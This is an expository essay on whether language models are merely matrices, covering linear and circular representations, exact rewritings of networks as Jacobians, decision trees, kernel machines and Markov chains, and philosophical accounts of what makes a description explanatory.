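A low-rank change does not make the original matrix low-rank. If W has rank 4,096, adding a matrix of rank 16 cannot bring its rank below 4,080. The adapter alone compactly describes the difference between two models, but it describes almost nothing else about either model.

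### Concepts as directions

Transformers' activations are often close to low rank even though their weight matrices are not, according to earlier work cited by Staats and colleagues. But *Variance Is Not Importance* showed that keeping only the few directions with most of the variance can ruin a model's predictions.

The linear representation hypothesis is the more specific claim that a model represents a concept, such as whether a text is in French, as a direction in its activations. The dot product of the activation vector and that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The network doesn't have to be linear for this to hold, because nonlinear layers could compute whether a text is in French and then store the result along that direction.

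Suppose the direction for a concept is (0.6, 0.8) and the current activation is (2, 1). The dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with the direction is zero. Researchers can also add the direction to an activation to make the concept stronger.

Finding a direction is easier than showing that the network uses it. Researchers usually find one by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. Millière and Buckner explain why a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the property.

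The better test is to change the activation and see whether the output changes as predicted. If removing the direction for French makes the model continue in English but leaves its other abilities intact, the model was probably using that direction. Researchers can also copy the activation's component along that direction from one text into the model's processing of another. Staats and colleagues mention work on toxic language in which subtracting certain directions made a model's output less harmful.

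A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so researchers have to compare the effect of the chosen push with that of equally large pushes in random directions. Success with one concept in such an experiment also does not show that the model represents other concepts in the same way.

### Circles, helices and curves

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, do not fit on a line. Monday and Sunday are neighbours, but a model that placed the days along one direction would put them at opposite ends. A circle avoids this problem, as it did for addition modulo 113.

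In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues looked for such shapes and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Changing the activation's position on the circle changed the answers, which is evidence that the models use the circles for this calculation.

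Models represent ordinary numbers in a more complicated way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers below 100 and found that the models represent a number roughly as a helix. One part of the representation grows linearly with the number, and other parts go round in circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 7 and 17 are at the same point on the period-10 circle, which tracks the last digit, but 36 degrees apart on the period-100 circle. The researchers propose that the models add numbers by a version of the clock method.

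This may help explain why arithmetic performance fell so much in the curvature experiment. Merullo and colleagues, citing Kantamneni and Tegmark, note that their own results do not rule out that arithmetic relies on a delicate structure. A calculation that depends on several circles fitting together precisely could fail when an edit removes a few components, even if the model never memorised the sums.

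*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a curved structure in a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To write text with line breaks at a fixed width, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens and not characters. The researchers found that it represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Some attention heads rotate the curve so that the model can compare the count with the line width.

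All these shapes occupy few dimensions, so they fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which each concept has its own small subspace. A circle takes two dimensions, and a helix with four circles takes up to nine. But the weaker version leaves out the most useful part of the description. To tell which day comes after Saturday, one has to know the order of the days around the circle and how the model moves along it, not only that the days occupy a plane.

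### How much of a model these studies cover

The experiments that cut or rebuilt most of a model's weights used small models, such as BERT. In models with billions of weights, researchers cut a much smaller share. The curvature edit affected about 4 percent of the weights in OLMo-2 7B, and a LASER cut to one feed-forward matrix affects about 1 percent of GPT-J. Staats and colleagues measured the singular values of Llama 3.1 8B but cut weights only in BERT and Pythia-410M. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many weights as the largest language model in these three studies, none of which examined a mixture of experts.

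The studies of activations cover larger models but fewer tasks. Days, months, two-digit sums and line breaks all have a known order, so researchers know what shape to look for. Most of what a language model can do, such as following an argument or choosing a tone, has no known order of this kind. A clean direction or circle for one concept is evidence only about that concept, and nobody knows what share of a model's behaviour would break down into such pieces.

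## Exact rewritings of a network in simpler mathematical terms

The studies of directions and circles describe parts of a model. Other researchers have rewritten entire networks exactly, as a set of matrices, a decision tree, a weighted comparison with the training examples, or a table of probabilities. These forms sound simpler than a neural network, and three questions help judge whether they are. Can anyone build the form without first running the network? Is it shorter than the network's weights? Does it predict the network's output for new inputs?

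### One set of matrices for each input

In the small network that computes absolute differences, ReLU has the same effect at (3, 1) as multiplying the two numbers it receives by 1 and 0. Fixing those factors reduces the network to a product of matrices, which equals (1, −1). Doing the same at (1, 3) gives (−1, 1). Each matrix gives exactly the right answer for the input it came from, but neither shows that the network computes an absolute difference. Applying (1, −1) to (1, 3), for example, gives −2 instead of 2.

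Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did the same with whole language models. He treated each nonlinear step as a multiplication by some factor, ran the model on one text, and froze the factors at the values they had for that text:

- Normalisation divides (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54. The frozen version divides every vector by 3.54.
- Swish, the activation function in Qwen 3, multiplies a number z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When z is 2, this factor is 0.88, and the frozen version always multiplies by 0.88. Llama 3 uses a variant called SwiGLU, which multiplies the output of one matrix by the Swish of another matrix's output. There Golden froze the whole Swish part.
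- In attention, the frozen version keeps the softmax weights, so only the value matrix and a fixed average remain.

| Step | Frozen at | Output there | New input | Frozen version | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | (6, 8) | (1.70, 2.26) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Swish | 2 | 1.76 | −2 | −1.76 | −0.24 |
| Attention to (10, 0) and (0, 10) | Scores 2 and 0 | (8.8, 1.2) | Scores 0 and 2 | (8.8, 1.2) | (1.2, 8.8) |

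Once all the factors are frozen, the whole model collapses like any other stack of matrices. With x₀ to x_k for the embedding vectors of the tokens in the text, the result is

output = J₀ × x₀ + J₁ × x₁ + … + J_k × x_k

The output is the vector that the model then turns into token scores. Each token has its own matrix J, which depends on the entire text. Golden calls this set of matrices the detached Jacobian. An ordinary Jacobian lists how fast each output changes with each input, and multiplying it by the input does not reproduce the output. For example, Swish has a slope of 1.09 at z = 2, and 2 times that slope is 2.18, but the actual output is 1.76.

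The method works for models whose matrices have no added constants, as is the case for many open models. Golden applied it to Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, including a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The error was about a millionth of the output's size in 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a revised version for a 2025 workshop, reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise, so it comes from rounding.

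However, it is easy to be exact at a single input, because for any input and output, some rank-one matrix maps the input to the output. The matrix (0.6, 0.2) also gives 2 at (3, 1), although it has nothing to do with absolute differences. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". When Golden matched the strongest output directions of the matrices to tokens, he found plausible next words such as "most" and "first". The input directions matched words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin".

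Golden also found that the matrices had very low rank. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a single direction accounted for nearly all of the sum of squared singular values. He infers that a few directions can approximate the model's whole computation. A low stable rank alone does not establish this, because directions with very little variance can have large effects on perplexity. The finding also applies only to the matrices for one text at a time, and the weights, which produce different matrices for every text, can still have full rank.

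The main limit, as Golden acknowledges, is that each text has its own matrices, which hold only for that text. Even a short distance away in embedding space, the matrices would be extremely different. The revised version therefore calls the models "pointwise linear" instead of locally linear.

In a steering experiment, Golden took matrices from an intermediate layer of Qwen 3 8B while it was processing "The Golden Gate", then blended their effect into its processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model went on to describe the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas without the change it had written about people standing beside a building. The matrices had evidently captured something about the bridge, but they did not predict what the model would normally write about a painting.

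Nobody can compute the matrices without running the model, because the frozen factors come from a run. The matrices also soon take up more space than the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. Predicting the next token of an eight-token text requires eight matrices, which took about 10 seconds to compute, and the following prediction requires nine new ones. After about 20 generated tokens, the matrices computed so far contain more numbers than the model has weights. Storing only the strongest directions would take far less space, but the rewriting would no longer be exact.

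The method is more useful when the question is about one input. *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (Golden, Sandler and York, 2025) applies it to a network trained on genetic data, to learn how the effect of one gene depends on others. A biologist can learn about this from the matrix for a single organism, and compare that matrix with those of other organisms.

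### Pieces and decision trees

In a ReLU network, the same frozen matrix often applies to more than one input, as (1, −1) does for every pair whose first number is larger. The points where ReLU units switch on or off divide the possible inputs into regions, and within each region the network multiplies the input by a single matrix and adds a constant vector. Such a function is called piecewise linear.

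In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) showed that networks with ReLU, absolute values or max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several numbers) are compositions of max-affine splines. A max-affine spline computes several affine functions (linear maps plus a constant) of the same input and outputs the largest. The regions don't have to be listed, because the slopes and constants already determine where each function is largest. ReLU is the special case with two affine functions (*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, 2022). Researchers still use this framework, for example in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026).

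For the absolute-difference network, the spline form is very good:

output = the larger of x − y and y − x

Anyone can derive this short rewriting from the weights without running the network, and it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. This depends on there being only two pieces.

A ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network with M units has up to 2^M on/off combinations. Twenty units allow about a million, and 300 allow about 10⁹⁰. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that networks can reach this maximum, since M units are enough to encode a decision tree with 2^M endpoints. But many networks have fewer combinations. If a network has two inputs and one layer of 20 units, each unit draws one line across the plane, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions, each with one combination.

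A limited set of inputs can reduce the number further. The 512 ReLU units in the network that adds modulo 113 allow about 10¹⁵⁴ combinations, but the network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so at most 12,769 combinations can occur. A list of the frozen matrices for every input would reproduce every answer, but it would not show that the network uses angles.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) rewrites the same pieces as a decision tree, which is a series of questions where each answer leads to another question or to a result. The absolute-difference network needs only one question. If x is larger than y, the result is x − y, and otherwise it is y − x. In a larger ReLU network, each question is whether a unit's input is positive. The questions for later layers depend on the earlier answers, and each path ends in a matrix. The questions can be hard to interpret because each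 one may concern a weighted sum of all the inputs, which for a small photograph could mean thousands of pixel values.

Aytekin proves that a neural network is exactly equivalent to a decision tree, and extends the result to any activation function. With ReLU, each unit needs two branches, since it multiplies its input by either 0 or 1. Swish multiplies almost every input by a different factor, so an exact tree could need a separate branch for each value the computer can represent. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is up to 65,536 branches for a single unit. Aytekin claims computational advantages only for small networks.

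Following one path does not require writing out the whole tree, but it does require evaluating the units layer by layer, which is the same as running the network. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to build trees from decisions the network has already made, with each decision supplying one path. A tree built only from recorded paths gives no output for an input that follows a different path.

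The piecewise linear form is generally not exact for language models. Their activation functions are smooth, and attention multiplies activations by other activations, so even a small change to the input can change the matrices.

### Trained networks as kernel machines

A kernel machine answers a question by comparing it with stored training examples. For a new input x and training examples x₁ to x_m, it computes

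output = a₁ × K(x, x₁) + … + a_m × K(x, x_m) + b

The function K, called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. The coefficients a₁ to a_m set how much each example counts, and b is a constant. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) notes that people usually choose the kernel in advance. With a common choice, similarity falls with distance, so the nearest examples determine the answer, and anyone can look them up.

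Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that training with vanishingly small steps always produces a model of roughly this form. In each step, a training example changes the output for a new input x in proportion to the neural tangent kernel, the dot product of the gradients for the two inputs. Adding up these dot products over the whole of training gives what Domingos calls the path kernel:

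K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ (gradient at x) · (gradient at xᵢ) dt

The coefficient aᵢ is an average over training of how sensitive the loss was to the output for example i, and b is the output of the untrained network.

Suppose the network with two weights in a row trains on a single example, with input 1 and target 1, and the product of its weights starts at 0.001. At time 5, the product is 0.957, so the network outputs about 1.91 for the input 2. In the kernel form, K(2, 1) is 6.27, the coefficient is 0.305 and b is 0.002, which also gives about 1.91. But calculating 6.27 and 0.305 requires the product of the weights at every moment of training, including its final value, which is enough to calculate the output without the kernel.

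Domingos described the weights as a superposition of the training examples. He argued that his theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data. In his account, training only selects from features that already exist, which are the gradients of a function that engineers chose.

The main objection is that these gradients depend on the weights, which training changes. An example is the task of filling in the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?). In a single matrix, the missing entry shares no weights with the known ones, so the kernel between them is zero and training never changes the missing entry. In a product of two matrices, the missing entry shares weights with two of the known ones. If the weights start small, the kernel between these entries begins near zero and grows with the weights, which brings the missing entry close to 4. Training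 therefore creates the similarity that produces this answer. Domingos's argument works better for lazy training, where the kernel hardly changes.

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, note that in networks of finite width the kernel may change during training and depend on the data. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses a related kernel whose path depends on the training algorithm, examples and time. The kernel therefore can't be specified before training and used to predict what training will produce.

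Domingos acknowledged another difference from ordinary kernel machines, which use the same coefficients and b for every input. His depend on the new input x, so the formula places much weaker limits on what the model can do.

In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed this dependence for classifiers and allowed training steps of ordinary size. They saved the weights after every step and drew a straight line from each set of weights to the next. They averaged the new input's gradient along each line, while keeping the training examples' gradients at their values from the start of the step. They kept b constant by setting the last layer's starting weights to zero, which makes the untrained network give the same output for every input.

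In general, this method gives a separate kernel machine for each training step. The steps can share one set of coefficients only if the slope of the loss never changes. Bell and colleagues kept the slope constant by treating the logarithm of softmax as part of the network. The loss is then the negative of one of the network's outputs, so its slope is always −1. As a result, the coefficients contain almost no information, and Bell and colleagues write that nearly all the information the network uses is in the kernel.

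For a small network that sorted artificial data into three classes, the formula reproduced the outputs to the limit of the computer's precision when it used 100 points along each line. For a network that classified handwritten digits, a comparison of 1, 10 and 200 points per line showed that an accurate match required careful averaging. The training examples that contributed most to an answer were not simply the closest ones, so the usual way of interpreting a kernel machine does not carry over.

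Guo and colleagues corrected Domingos's formula for larger steps in a different way, by adding a term that grows with the step size and gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. Their version covers SGD and SGD with momentum, but their assumptions exclude ReLU. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows that the original form also holds when the step size varies during training.

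The kernel form can predict the output for any new input, but this requires calculating that input's gradient at every stage of training. It also takes far more storage than the network. Applying the method of Bell and colleagues to Llama 3.1 405B would require saving the weights from more than a million training steps. At 810 gigabytes per set, the weights would take up nearly a billion gigabytes, in addition to the training text. Unlike the finished weights, the kernel form shows how much each training example contributed to an answer.

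### A language model as a single matrix

Another rewriting turns a language model, including its nonlinearities, into a single fixed matrix that works for every input. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the state is the entire text that the model can see. Generating a token moves the model to a new state, the old text with the token added. When the text has reached its maximum length, the first token drops out to make room.

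The matrix lists the probability of moving from each possible text to every other. It acts on a vector with a 1 for the current text and a 0 for all others. The model's nonlinearities disappear because each text has its own set of probabilities, which need not resemble those for similar texts.

Zekri and colleagues built such a matrix for a small model whose input is at most three digits, each 0 or 1. They trained the model on 40 digits generated by a rule that depends on whether the sum of the previous three digits is even or odd. There are 2 possible texts of one digit, 4 of two and 8 of three, so the matrix has 14 rows and 14 columns. Only 28 of its 196 entries can be nonzero, because each text can lead to just two others. To fill in the matrix, they gave the model every possible text and recorded its probabilities for the next digit.

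This procedure is impossible for a large model. Zekri and colleagues calculate that the matrix for GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries, while the model's training text contained about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. The matrix includes the model's probabilities for texts that nobody has written, but the only general way to find those probabilities is to run the model on the texts.

The equivalence also holds regardless of what a model has learned. Zekri and colleagues prove it for any model that turns a limited number of tokens into probabilities for the next one, whatever its internal structure. A model with random weights has a matrix of the same size as a trained one, with nonzero entries in the same places. Even the absolute difference becomes linear in this form. For whole numbers from 0 to 9, a matrix with one column for each of the 100 pairs and one row for each of the 10 possible answers gives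 the right answer for every pair.

The theory of Markov chains allows some predictions without running the model. If every token always has some chance of coming next, the prompt's effect eventually fades, and the long-run frequency of each text is the same for every prompt. In the small model, this took about 300 steps at the ordinary temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.2, the prompt still had an effect after a million steps.

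For a large model, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. It depends on the smallest probability of moving from one maximum-length text to another in as many steps as the text has tokens. GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶²⁸ such texts, and the probabilities of moving to them from any given text add up to 1, so the smallest cannot exceed 1 in 10⁹⁶²⁸. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing until the model has generated around 10⁹⁶³¹ tokens.

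Zekri and colleagues also used the Markov form to study how well models generalise, meaning how accurately they predict the matrix's entries after seeing only a minute fraction of them in training. The matrix lists the values a perfect model would have to produce, but it does not show how a model computes them. GPT-3 computes all 10⁹⁶³² entries of its matrix from 175 billion weights, so the neural network is by far the shorter description.

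## When a description of a network explains its behaviour

Frozen matrices, decision trees and tables of probabilities can all reproduce a network's output exactly without helping people understand what the network does. Philosophers of science have tried to work out what a description needs, besides being true, to count as an explanation. The explanation claim depends on their answer, because the matrices could determine everything a network does and still leave much of it unexplained.

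### The square peg and the round hole

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Reductionism and the nature of psychology*, used the example of a peg and a board with two holes, a square one 1 inch wide and a round one 1 inch across. A rigid square peg slightly less than 1 inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why. The peg's diagonal is about 1.41 inches, so its corners hit the edge of the round hole.

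Someone with a complete list of the particles in the peg and the board, and enough computing power, could also calculate where every particle would go and so predict that the peg gets stuck. Putnam denied that this calculation would explain why. Andrew Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* (1974) reports his view that an explanation has to bring out the relevant features of a situation and not bury them in irrelevant information. So particle physics can explain the peg's rigidity, and the rigidity can help explain why the peg gets stuck, without particle physics explaining why it gets stuck.

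The weights of the network that adds modulo 113 determine that it answers 7 for 60 + 60, just as the particle list determines what happens to the peg. The network's decoded method, which adds angles on a circle, corresponds to the geometry.

Lugg was not convinced. He pointed out that one can treat every deduction as an explanation and say that only some explanations are revealing, a word Putnam used himself. He also argued that reductionists, who hold that the laws of higher-level sciences reduce to those of lower-level ones, need only show that the higher-level laws can be derived, not that the derivation is enlightening.

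Putnam also argued that the laws of a higher-level science follow from physics only with the help of extra facts that are accidental from the point of view of physics. Similarly, nobody could tell from a weight file what text the model would produce without also having the code and the list of tokens. Swapping "cat" and "dog" in that list would change the text on the screen without changing any weights. Lugg answered that physicists accept such additions all the time. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow approximately from Newton's only if the central mass is much larger than the others and all the masses are far apart, and calculating the pressure of a gas requires facts about its container. By the same standard, someone who says "just matrices" can fairly add the code, the tokens and the input to the description.

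### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. He called these the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels.

For the addition network, the problem is to add modulo 113, and the procedure is to combine angles. The matrices contain the numbers used in this procedure, and a chip does the arithmetic. The clock and pizza networks solve the same problem by different procedures, so we cannot infer the procedure from the problem alone. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained used the same procedure with different numbers, so the procedure does not depend on one particular set of weights.

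Transistors are at a lower level than matrices in this scheme. If a lower-level description were always the better explanation, people who say that a language model is "just matrices" ought to say "just transistors" instead. But the same weights give practically the same answers on different kinds of chip, and a patient enough person could do the calculations on paper. These people presumably leave out the transistors because they make no difference to what they want to describe, which is also Putnam's reason for leaving out the particles.

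### What would happen if something changed

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposed a test that depends less on what people find enlightening. An explanation should show how the outcome would change if someone intervened on one of the conditions it mentions. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up will not prevent it, so the reading does not explain the storm. A drop in air pressure explains both the reading and the storm.

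The geometry of the peg passes this test. If someone trims the peg to under 0.707 inches wide, its diagonal will be less than an inch and it will go through the round hole. Widening the hole to 1.42 inches also works. Painting the peg or making it of steel instead of oak will not help.

Saying that a model multiplies matrices doesn't explain why it answers a question correctly. Models that answer incorrectly also multiply matrices, as do models with random weights. The complete list of weights is a much better candidate for an explanation, since it differs between these models. Anyone who claims that the matrices explain the answer has a stronger case if they rely on that list.

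### Do the weights already answer every question?

The list of weights seems to pass Woodward's test perfectly. Setting a weight to zero and running the network shows exactly what would happen if that weight were zero, whereas the decoded method gives only an approximation. A reductionist can therefore say that the weights give the whole truth about the network, and that people want a shorter description only because their memory and patience are limited.

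Much of this reply is correct. In principle, someone could derive every fact the decoded method contains about the finished network from the network's weights. But they would still have to find out which changes to the weights matter. The addition network has about 26 billion pairs of weights, and testing the removal of one pair means running 12,769 sums. The decoded method groups these changes by whether they disturb the ten directions that carry the waves. That grouping is a fact about the network, whether or not anyone finds it useful.

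Researchers also can't answer some questions from the weights, even with unlimited computing power. The weights determine how the finished model would behave if someone altered it, but not how different training would have changed it. For example, the addition networks did not make the late jump to right answers on unseen pairs when trained without weight decay, and researchers could not learn this from one network's final weights. They also could not learn what a network with a different random start would do.

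In *The multiple realizability argument against reductionism* (1999), the philosopher Elliott Sober criticises the argument that higher-level sciences cannot be reduced to physics because physically different systems can share the same higher-level property. He notes that his earlier work defended reductionism about single events but rejected it for higher-level laws. This distinction helps with addition networks, where each answer is a single event that follows from the network's weights. The claim that networks trained this way add angles is a generalisation about many sets of weights, and no single set implies it.

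The claim that weights determine behaviour gives even a committed reductionist no reason to stop investigating, because a great deal can remain unexplained. Lugg wrote that reductionists could consistently want most of the effort to go into higher-level sciences, because "to effect a reduction one needs something reasonably well worked out to reduce". Before anyone could derive from the weights that the network adds angles, someone had to think of angles and find the directions that represent them.

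### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. In Brown's retelling (*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, 2014), an engineer would trace the parts, draw a circuit diagram and then understand the radio. A biologist would get a hundred radios, snip one transistor out of each and record what happened. The diagram is enough for the engineer partly because a radio is fairly simple and the engineer already knows what such parts do.

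In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the biologist's approach on a harder case. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari game console used a nearly identical version. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing with acid, photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections of its 3,510 switching transistors. A simulation built from this map could run the early stages of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* while recording the state of every transistor, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

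Engineers know how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to a circuit that does arithmetic, and stores the result. Jonas and Kording checked whether standard methods for analysing brain data would lead to that description.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, such as ones that hold a bit and ones that invert a signal | All the transistors are physically of one type |
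| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | Transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two bits |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences for certain brightness levels | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
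| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* the accumulator does not affect the registers | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they do not show how the chip processes information |

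Jonas and Kording disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn. Disabling a transistor made no difference to any game in about 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, and stopped only one game in 186. No transistor specialises in a game, so they say it would be grossly misleading to call those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

The six patterns bear most directly on the claim about structure. They are real low-dimensional structure in a system whose parts are all known, and some of them match signals that engineers consider important. But they don't show how the chip fetches and carries out instructions. Likewise, a finding that a few directions account for most of a language model's activity could be true and still not explain how the model works.

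Some of these failures came from the experiment's setup. The programs for the games are stored in memory outside the chip, so no part of the processor could contain *Donkey Kong*. A language model's weights do contain facts and skills, so removing some weights may tell us more. Jonas and Kording also counted a transistor as necessary only if the game failed to draw its first frame without it, a test that involves nearly everything the chip does. They wrote that the results would have meant more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. It would also have helped them to know that processors contain adders, which they could then have looked for.

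Nanda and colleagues had both advantages, since their network performed only one operation and they knew that waves were well suited to computing it. The microprocessor study is therefore stronger evidence against searching data without a hypothesis than against intervening on parts of a system.

The comparison with a chip may also be too optimistic. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain as it can a processor. The same is true of trained networks, because gradient descent doesn't have to produce anything like the named modules that engineers designed into the 6502.

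### Understanding the recipe instead of the weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that people understand a network best through its architecture, its objective (the loss), its learning rule and its training data. A network that recognises objects can be defined in under 100 lines of code, and students who learn those lines can adapt them to other problems. Someone who had only the trained weights, and no idea how the network learned, could use it for the task it already performs but not much else.

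Their argument rests on compressibility. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go. Even if we count only reasonable games, with 800 moves and 100 choices for each move, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰, so a rule that eliminates half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that good play depends on a very long list of rules, and that however many a player knows, the rest still contain a lot of useful information.

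They expect the same of any system that deals with the ordinary world. No general principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them. A network that holds as much information about thousands of other things has to store a great deal that no short description can replace. At the time, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions were no easier for a person to understand.

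*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had raised related questions about artificial networks, where researchers can know every connection, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and every training example. What would they have to say about such a network to have understood it, and could they have reached that understanding with fewer measurements? In the paper's example of a linear network with 5,000 units, low-rank connections confine the activity to six dimensions, so researchers do not have to track each unit separately. This helps with the question about measurements, but it does not establish what researchers would have to say to have understood the network.

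Lillicrap and Kording said that successfully understanding trained networks would mean having a language for describing networks in which people could write a Go program or an image classifier directly, without training. They did not claim that such understanding is impossible. The idealised networks built for modular addition come close to that standard, but they don't refute the argument from compressibility, because modular addition is more like tic-tac-toe than Go.

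But explaining one ability may not require compressing everything a model knows. A model may retrieve facts about balloons in a few regular steps even if the facts themselves can't be compressed. Lillicrap and Kording's argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone will write a short description of a whole language model, but less reason to doubt that someone could describe how the model finds the capital of a country or adds two numbers.

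### What the recipe leaves out

The training recipe is most useful for explaining why an ability arises. A language model can translate because its training text contained several languages and because predicting that text rewards representing what the languages have in common. Inspecting the weights, however closely, would not reveal this history. The recipe also suggests interventions, such as removing a language from the training text to see whether the ability disappears.

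This description is much less useful for explaining how a particular model does a task. Addition networks trained the same way ended up using different frequencies, and a small change to attention switched them from the "clock" algorithm to the "pizza" algorithm. Researchers found both results by examining the trained networks.

A defender of the recipe could include the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The recipe then determines the final weights exactly, apart from rounding. But this is the reductionist's reply again, applied to training instead of to the trained network. It also takes more computation, because getting an answer would mean repeating the whole training run, and the result would be the same file of weights that nobody knew how to interpret.

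Someone can also know the code without knowing what it will do. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, could not fully explain why two of their own fixes for training worked. Lillicrap and Kording wrote that "we undeniably understand these lines of code", which is true of what each line computes but not yet of what happens when a computer runs the lines a million times.

### Laws for the training process

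Simon and colleagues want to fill this gap with a mathematical theory of how networks train, which they call learning mechanics. Researchers can already record everything that happens during training, so in their view the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Millions of interacting quantities follow known equations that are too interdependent to solve. Physicists solved a similar problem with gases by predicting pressure and temperature instead of the path of each molecule.

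The theory would do the same for networks. It should start from the equations of training, make numerical predictions that experiments can refute, help engineers, and have openly stated limits. Deep linear networks are one of the solvable cases it would build on.

Theory already helps engineers choose the step size for training. With ordinary settings, the best step size for a transformer gets smaller as the model gets wider, so engineers cannot copy it from a small model to a large one. A theory of very wide networks led to μP, a different way of scaling the starting weights and steps. With μP, the best step size stays nearly the same as the width changes, so engineers can find it on a small model using little compute. The theory passes Woodward's test because it correctly predicts the effect of changing the width. However, it strictly applies only as width goes to infinity, and Simon and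 colleagues say that it does not fully account for how well μP works at practical widths.

Scaling laws are another example. Loss falls approximately as a power of compute. If the exponent were −0.05, ten times as much compute would lower the loss by 11 percent, and a hundred times as much by 21 percent. Researchers find the exponent by fitting a curve to earlier runs. No theory can yet reliably predict it for realistic models, so the law describes a regularity that still needs an explanation.

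Networks with different designs can also behave alike. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with two quite different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Behaviour that many systems share probably depends on something they have in common, such as the structure of their training data, rather than on the details of any one set of weights. The evidence that networks also develop similar internal representations is less settled, because it depends on how researchers measure similarity.

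Lillicrap and Kording had already objected to the comparison with gases. Any molecule of a gas can replace another, and none keeps a long record of its past, whereas a neuron may be unique and have a memory going back to the animal's birth. They were writing about brains, but a network's weights are not interchangeable either. Their objection is a reason to doubt that laws for aggregates can show what a model will write about balloons, but not to doubt the laws themselves, since μP and scaling laws predict aggregates such as the average loss fairly well.

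Simon and colleagues answer several other objections:

- People have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. They reply that large networks have only recently given theorists so much to measure, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.
- The systems that theorists can solve are far simpler than language models. They agree that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off, but say that theories of small parts are already useful.
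- A theory of data might matter more than a theory of networks. They think both are necessary, and they list a description of natural data among the open problems.
- AI systems may work out the theory before people do. They expect people and AI to do this work together for some time, and argue that human oversight will require a theory that people can understand.

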